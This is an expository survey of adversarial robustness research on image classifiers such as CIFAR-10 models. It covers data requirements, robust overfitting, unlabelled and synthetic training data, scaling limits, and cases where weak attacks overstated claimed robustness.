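Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found the same contrast between MNIST and CIFAR-10 as in the 2017 experiments. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network classified all of the attacked training images correctly but only 47% of the attacked test images, while on MNIST the gap between training and test accuracy was small. They suspected that CIFAR-10 has too few images for a standard network to learn robustness.

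To test this, they trained networks on random subsets of different sizes. A network needed far more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than on clean images. The pattern was clearest on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers with more than 600,000 training images, where clean accuracy stopped improving long before robust accuracy did.

### Why robustness can take more examples

Schmidt and colleagues explain the difference with an artificial task in which each class is a cloud of points around a centre:

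```
y = +1 or −1, with equal probability
x = y · θ + noise, normal with variance σ² in each of d coordinates
```

The unknown vector θ has length √d, so a typical coordinate is about 1 in size. The noise σ grows in proportion to the fourth root of d.

In one case, d = 3,072 (the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image), every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, and σ = 3.7. The simplest learner takes one labelled example and uses y · x as the weights of a linear classifier. These weights are mostly noise, but their errors nearly cancel on a clean new example, so the classifier is wrong on only about one in 10,000 such examples.

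The noise in the weights does not cancel under attack, because an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of ε lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Noise raises the average absolute weight from 1 to about 3.1, and at ε = 0.4 the classifier is wrong about 80% of the time. Averaging five examples reduces the noise in each weight and lowers the error under the same attack to about 0.2%.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed for robustness in this task grows roughly as ε²√d, while one example is enough for clean accuracy at any d. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, but this growth rate doesn't imply that CIFAR-10 needs 55 times as many images. The formula also contains ε² and unspecified constants, and the proven minimum is smaller by a factor of log d, which is about 8 here. Five examples were more than enough in the case described above.

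The lower bound holds for every learning algorithm. After a few noisy examples, the best estimate of θ is small in every coordinate. As far as the learner can tell, new examples of class +1 are spread around this estimate and those of class −1 around its negative. If no coordinate of the estimate is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from examples of class +1 and add it to those of class −1. Both classes are then centred on zero, so any classifier is right only half the time. More examples make the estimate larger, until the attacker can no longer cancel it. The same shift works against every classifier trained on the same data, which may partly explain why attacks transfer between networks.

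### Why thresholds help on MNIST

The result changes in a second task by Schmidt and colleagues, where every feature is either 1 or −1 and matches the pattern of its class slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for clean accuracy, and a linear classifier again needs many more for robustness.

But a learner can now round every coordinate to 1 or −1 before classifying. This undoes any attack that changes each coordinate by less than 1, just as rounding protects black and white MNIST pixels from small changes. Robust accuracy therefore equals clean accuracy, and one training example is enough for both. Rounding does not work in the first task, because the coordinates can take any value and many lie so close to the threshold that a small change pushes them across.

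MNIST images are nearly binary, so the same trick should reduce the number of images needed. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with two fixed filters, ReLU(x − ε) and ReLU(x − (1 − ε)), which have the same thresholds that the 2017 network learned. Networks with these filters needed significantly fewer training images for the same robust accuracy. At ε = 0.1, the filters gave nearly the best robustness then known, even with ordinary training. This success probably depends on ε being small, because Mądry and colleagues had found that PGD completely defeated their own hand-built versions.

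On CIFAR-10, thresholds made no significant difference. Photographs contain many intermediate pixel values, and a network has to learn from the training images how to be robust to changes in those values.

### Robust overfitting

A network can also lose robustness by training for too long. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter repeated the 2017 CIFAR-10 experiment and measured accuracy on attacked test images throughout. They cut the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, this accuracy jumped to 56.8%. It then declined for the rest of training, to 48.6%, even though the loss on attacked training images was still falling.

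They called this robust overfitting. In ordinary training of deep networks, test performance usually keeps improving slightly or stays level, so people train for as long as they can afford. Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting on four datasets:

| Dataset | Norm and limit | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
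| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet result comes from further training of a network that others had published. The network's robust accuracy varied a lot from epoch to epoch at the end of training, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

The remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the point where robust accuracy was highest. It also changes how to interpret earlier comparisons between training methods. Zhang and colleagues had reported 56.6% robust accuracy for TRADES and 47.0% for the 2017 method. When Rice and colleagues trained a TRADES network to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%, so the published result depended on stopping early. They then stopped the 2017 method early too, with the same architecture and the same kind of 20-step attack, and it reached 57.7%.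 They concluded that early stopping alone could match almost all the recent gains over the 2017 method.

They had picked the best weights by test accuracy, which inflates the result somewhat, but the effect was small. With an 18-layer network, choosing the weights by accuracy on 1,000 held-out training images gave 53.1% accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% when choosing them by test accuracy.

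"Virtually all" is a little too strong for TRADES. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained networks with TRADES and with the 2017 method, used held-out images to decide when to stop early, and tested the networks with stronger attacks. TRADES had 51.9% robust accuracy and the 2017 method 50.8%. Ten runs of the 2017 method varied by only about 0.2 points, so the 1.1-point difference is probably real, but it is about a ninth of the lead that Zhang and colleagues had reported.

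Rice and colleagues also tried the usual remedies for overfitting on the 18-layer network, this time training to the end. Penalties on large weights gave at most 47.0%. Cutout, which blanks out a square of each training image, gave 51.2%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, gave 50.9%. None did as well as early stopping. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly reduced the peak accuracy and did not remove the decline. Wider networks also overfit, but their best accuracy during training improved with width.

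This suggests that the 2017 network's 44.04% under AutoAttack is partly due to when its training ended. The early-stopped network of Rice and colleagues has 53.42% on RobustBench, though it is twice as wide. Gowal and colleagues measured 50.8% on a network of the same width as the 2017 one. The training settings of these two equally wide networks also differed in other ways, so early stopping may not explain all of the difference of almost seven points. Still, the later records look more impressive next to 44.04% than they would next to a well-trained version of the same method.

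### Photographs without labels

The next large improvement came from additional images. Labelling photographs by hand is slow, and Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, argued that most of the additional images do not need it. A robust network has to give the same answer everywhere close to an image, and one can train it to do so without knowing what the right answer is. An ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10 is also accurate enough on clean images to supply labels. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

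1. Train an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 labelled images.
2. Use it to label 500,000 additional images. These guesses are called pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new network on all 550,000 images with TRADES.

The additional images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, of which CIFAR-10 is a subset. Carmon and colleagues used a classifier to select images similar to those in CIFAR-10.

They proved that self-training works in the first artificial task of Schmidt and colleagues. There, the final weights are the average of pseudo-label times example:

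```
weights = a · θ + averaged noise
a = share of pseudo-labels that are right − share that are wrong
```

Suppose only 58% of the pseudo-labels are right. Then a is about 0.16, and the first term is much shorter than θ but still points in exactly the same direction, which is all that matters to a linear classifier of this kind. The noise shrinks as the number of images grows, so more images can make up for wrong labels. In their proof, matching the robustness guaranteed by a given number of labelled images takes 72 times as many unlabelled ones. That factor stays the same as d grows, and it may reflect the method of proof more than the number of images actually needed.

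Irrelevant images make self-training less efficient. If only half of the additional images belong to either class, self-training needs twice as many relevant images, and therefore four times as many images in total.

On CIFAR-10, the self-trained network had 62.5% accuracy under the strongest PGD attack that Carmon and colleagues tried, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%, which is further evidence that some of the usual loss of clean accuracy comes from too little data. Ordinary training with the same additional images gave 96.4% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack, so the images improve robustness only in combination with adversarial training.

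SVHN comes with 531,000 additional labelled images, so Carmon and colleagues could test how much the labels matter. Adding these images with pseudo-labels in place of the true ones raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points over training on the main set alone. Using the true labels added at most one more point.

RobustBench lists the CIFAR-10 network at 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack, 15.5 points above the 2017 network. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, which appeared the same month, also used unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images. Its network reaches 56.03%.

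### A larger network and better training

Gowal and colleagues raised the record to 65.87% in 2020 without a fundamentally new method. They trained more than 150 robust networks and combined the choices that helped. One was to replace the ReLU activation with the smooth function x/(1 + e^(−x)), known as SiLU or Swish. Other smooth functions did not reliably help, so smoothness alone cannot explain the improvement. Another was to average the network's weights over many training steps and use the average as the final network. Without additional images, this averaging improved robustness by as much as the switch to TRADES.

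The table gives robust accuracy from their paper and from RobustBench. Widths are again multiples of the standard width.

| Network | Training | CIFAR-10 only | With additional photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 layers, width 10 | 2017 method, stopped early | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 28 layers, width 10 | TRADES, stopped early | 51.91% | 59.45% |
| 28 layers, width 10 | Combined changes | – | 62.76% |
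| 34 layers, width 20 | Combined changes | 56.82% | – |
| 70 layers, width 16 | Combined changes | 57.14% | 65.87% |

Additional photographs contributed most, adding 7.6 points to the small network trained with the 2017 method and 8.7 points to the largest network. Growing the network from 36 million to 267 million weights added 3.1 points with the photographs, while growing it from 186 million to 267 million added only 0.3 without them. The size increases differ, so the comparison is rough, but a very large network seems to be of limited use when it can memorise its 50,000 training images.

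### Synthetic images

Later record-setting models trained on generated images instead of extra photographs. The images came from a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. It can make any number of new pictures by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. RobustBench does not count these pictures as extra data if the generator was trained only on the original training set.

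Synthetic images were at first slightly less useful than additional photographs. In 2021, the best network trained with additional photographs reached 66.56% robust accuracy, and the best one trained with 100 million synthetic images reached 66.10%. Both had 70 layers and a width of 16. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang and colleagues (2023) reached 70.69% with the same architecture and 50 million synthetic images.

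Smaller networks on RobustBench show the same improvement. A network with 28 layers and a width of 10 reached 63.38% robust accuracy with 100 million images from the earlier work, and 67.31% with 20 million from Wang and colleagues' better generator. Other training details changed too, but image quality, the explanation in the paper's title, is the most plausible reason for the gain.

Changes to the loss or the architecture have produced much smaller gains at this stage. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024) used the same small architecture with 20 million synthetic images and gained 0.4 points over Wang and colleagues. *Robust Principles* (2023) redesigned the large network and also gained 0.4 points, reaching 71.07%.

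A generator trained on the same 50,000 images as the classifier can still help it by producing variations that the classifier has not seen, even though these are not new photographs. The classifier then has less opportunity to memorise particular images and the attacks on them. Robust overfitting involves this kind of memorisation, so synthetic images probably help mainly by reducing that overfitting.

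### A scaling law and its ceiling

With 300 million synthetic images and a network of 94 layers, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024. This was still the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench in April 2026. The main steps since 2017 are:

| Year | Source | Network | Additional images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 34 layers, width 10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
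| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 28 layers, width 10 | 500,000 photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 70 layers, width 16 | Photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 70 layers, width 16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 94 layers, width 16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Clean accuracy also rose at every step. The last step gained three points with six times as many images and a deeper network. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* that training this network took 1.43 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations and processed 500 million images, counting repeats, as many as in 10,000 passes over the CIFAR-10 training set. A processor running continuously at 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 17 days.

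Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far this approach could go. They fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict performance from the resources used in training. Theirs relate robustness to the size of the network, the number of training images and the quality of the synthetic images. Scaling laws for neural networks usually have a form like

```
error = floor + A / (network size)^α + B / (number of images)^β
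```

where A, B, α, β and the floor come from fitting the formula to many training runs. Enlarging only the network leaves the data term unchanged, and the reverse is also true. For a given amount of computation there is therefore a best balance between the two.

Earlier record networks were some way from this balance. Bartoldson and colleagues report that they could beat the previous record with 20% less computation in training and 70% less for each image classified. Their smaller network on RobustBench, with 82 layers and a width of 8, fits this description. A layer's computation grows with the square of its width, so this network needs roughly 30% of the computation of one with 70 layers and a width of 16. It reaches 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for Wang and colleagues.

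The same laws imply that robust accuracy grows slowly and levels off at about 90%. If 10% error is the floor, Wang and colleagues' error was 19.3 points above it and Bartoldson and colleagues' was 16.3, so the latest record removed about a sixth of the removable error. Four more steps that each removed the same share would bring robust accuracy to only about 82%. If each step also needed six times as many images, the fourth network would need almost 400 billion. This is only a rough illustration, since the latest record also changed the size of the network and the balance of resources, but it shows why Bartoldson and colleagues consider a much higher record through scale alone impractical.

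The exact ceiling is less certain than the slow growth below it. The best network is 16 points short of 90%, so the estimate depends on the fitted formula holding far beyond any trained network. A new training method could also follow a different formula with a different ceiling.

### The comparison with people

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for the cause of the ceiling in the attacked images. The human accuracy of about 90%, which matches the predicted ceiling, comes from a small study in which they showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. They attribute people's errors to invalid images, which the attack has changed so much that the original label no longer fits. The robust accuracy test counts a network's answer on such an image as wrong even when it matches the label people give.

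The best network is wrong on 26.3% of attacked images. If people would correctly read every image the network got right, an overall human accuracy of 90% means they misread nearly four in ten of the images that fooled it. A considerable part of the remaining error would then come from the test rather than the network. The other 16 points or so are a real difference between the network and people.

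Human accuracy could fall below 90% under other conditions. AutoAttack optimised these changes to fool one particular network, and people might do worse against an attack designed to confuse them. Accuracy could also fall as networks improve. Attacks on robust networks tend to add visible features of another class, so a more robust network may be fooled mainly by images that also look wrong to people. Given these limits and the small size of the study, the match between the predicted ceiling and the human estimate suggests but does not establish that invalid images cause the ceiling.

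Invalid images also make it harder to choose a target for robust accuracy. A network with 95% robust accuracy at this limit would presumably keep the original label on many images that people label differently, as the most robust MNIST networks did.

### Claims of higher robustness

Small additions to existing networks are attractive because progress through scale now takes so much computation, but their measured benefit often depends on the attack. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a small module that rescales the values inside an adversarially trained 18-layer network. Accuracy rose from 49.1% to 58.7% under 20-step PGD, but only from 44.3% to 47.3% under AutoAttack. Two 2021 modules in the same comparison, CAS and CIFS, improved accuracy under PGD but slightly reduced it under AutoAttack.

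Larger networks and additional data do not prevent weaker attacks from overstating robustness. Gowal and colleagues trained their largest network with MART, a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified images. The network had 71.08% accuracy under 20-step PGD, which would have been a record by a wide margin in 2020. Stronger attacks reduced its accuracy to 60.63%.

AutoAttack can be misleading too, as the earlier MeanSparse example showed. MeanSparse replaces values inside a trained network that are close to their average with the average itself, so that small changes disappear. Added to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, it has 75.28% under AutoAttack, which looks like a new record. An attack adapted to the component leaves 73.10%. RobustBench has three cases of this kind:

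| Addition | Original network | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the 2024 record network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on the *Robust Principles* network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, on the best 2021 network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In every case the addition seemed to improve the network, but the extended network turned out to perform worse than the original. The neural ODE block, which computes its output by simulating a continuous process, lost its apparent advantage in a simple test where the testers made adversarial images on the original network and tried them on the extended one.

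Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (unrelated to the 2023 work on diffusion models), includes this kind of test when evaluating a replacement for a network's final layer. The new layer compares an image's features with typical features of each class. Because these typical features depend on the network's first guess, a tiny change to the image can change them abruptly, and gradients are of little use to an attacker. Wang acknowledges that standard attacks would therefore make the defence look too strong, and also attacks several substitute networks, including the original network.

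In September 2026, Habibi and colleagues reported 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, averaged over five training runs at the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8. In their network, each feature is a point on a circle. The network repeatedly rotates these points, and neighbouring points pull each other towards agreement. This is meant to correct small disturbances in a few points. They first train the network without labels to give matching features for different versions of the same image, and then train it to classify. The two stages together take 3.99 × 10¹⁸ operations, 358 times fewer than for the 2024 record.

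The figure is not directly comparable with those on the main leaderboard. The points on the circles start at random positions, so the same image can produce different outputs, and its gradient is noisy. Habibi and colleagues therefore used a version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, which runs two APGD attacks, averages the gradient over 20 random starts at every step, and leaves out FAB and Square Attack. They ran Square Attack separately and measured 81.81% accuracy under it, which they reasonably take as evidence against gradient masking.

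Habibi and colleagues' own transfer test suggests the opposite. They made PGD images on a 50-layer residual network and tested them on the new network, which classified only 70.59% correctly. This attack never used the new network's gradients, yet it lowered accuracy by six points more than the white-box attack, so the white-box attack must have missed many image changes that fool the network. Robust accuracy against both attacks together is at most 70.59%, below the 2024 record. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adapted attacks may reduce it further.

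The new network also lost an unusually large amount of accuracy under transfer attack, falling 16 points from its clean level of 86.81%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues lost only 1.3 points when attacked with images made on an ordinary network. The substitute networks differ, but a network with the same kind of robustness should not be so easy to fool with images made on another network.

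When Habibi and colleagues let each feature move on a sphere in four dimensions instead of on a circle, clean accuracy rose to 92.06% and robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. They suggest that points on a circle are more tightly bound to their neighbours, which leaves an attacker less freedom. The circular version may also be nearly as vulnerable, but with gradients that are less useful for finding attacks. An attack that starts from the successful transfer images and continues with averaged gradients, using many more random starts per step, would help distinguish between these explanations.
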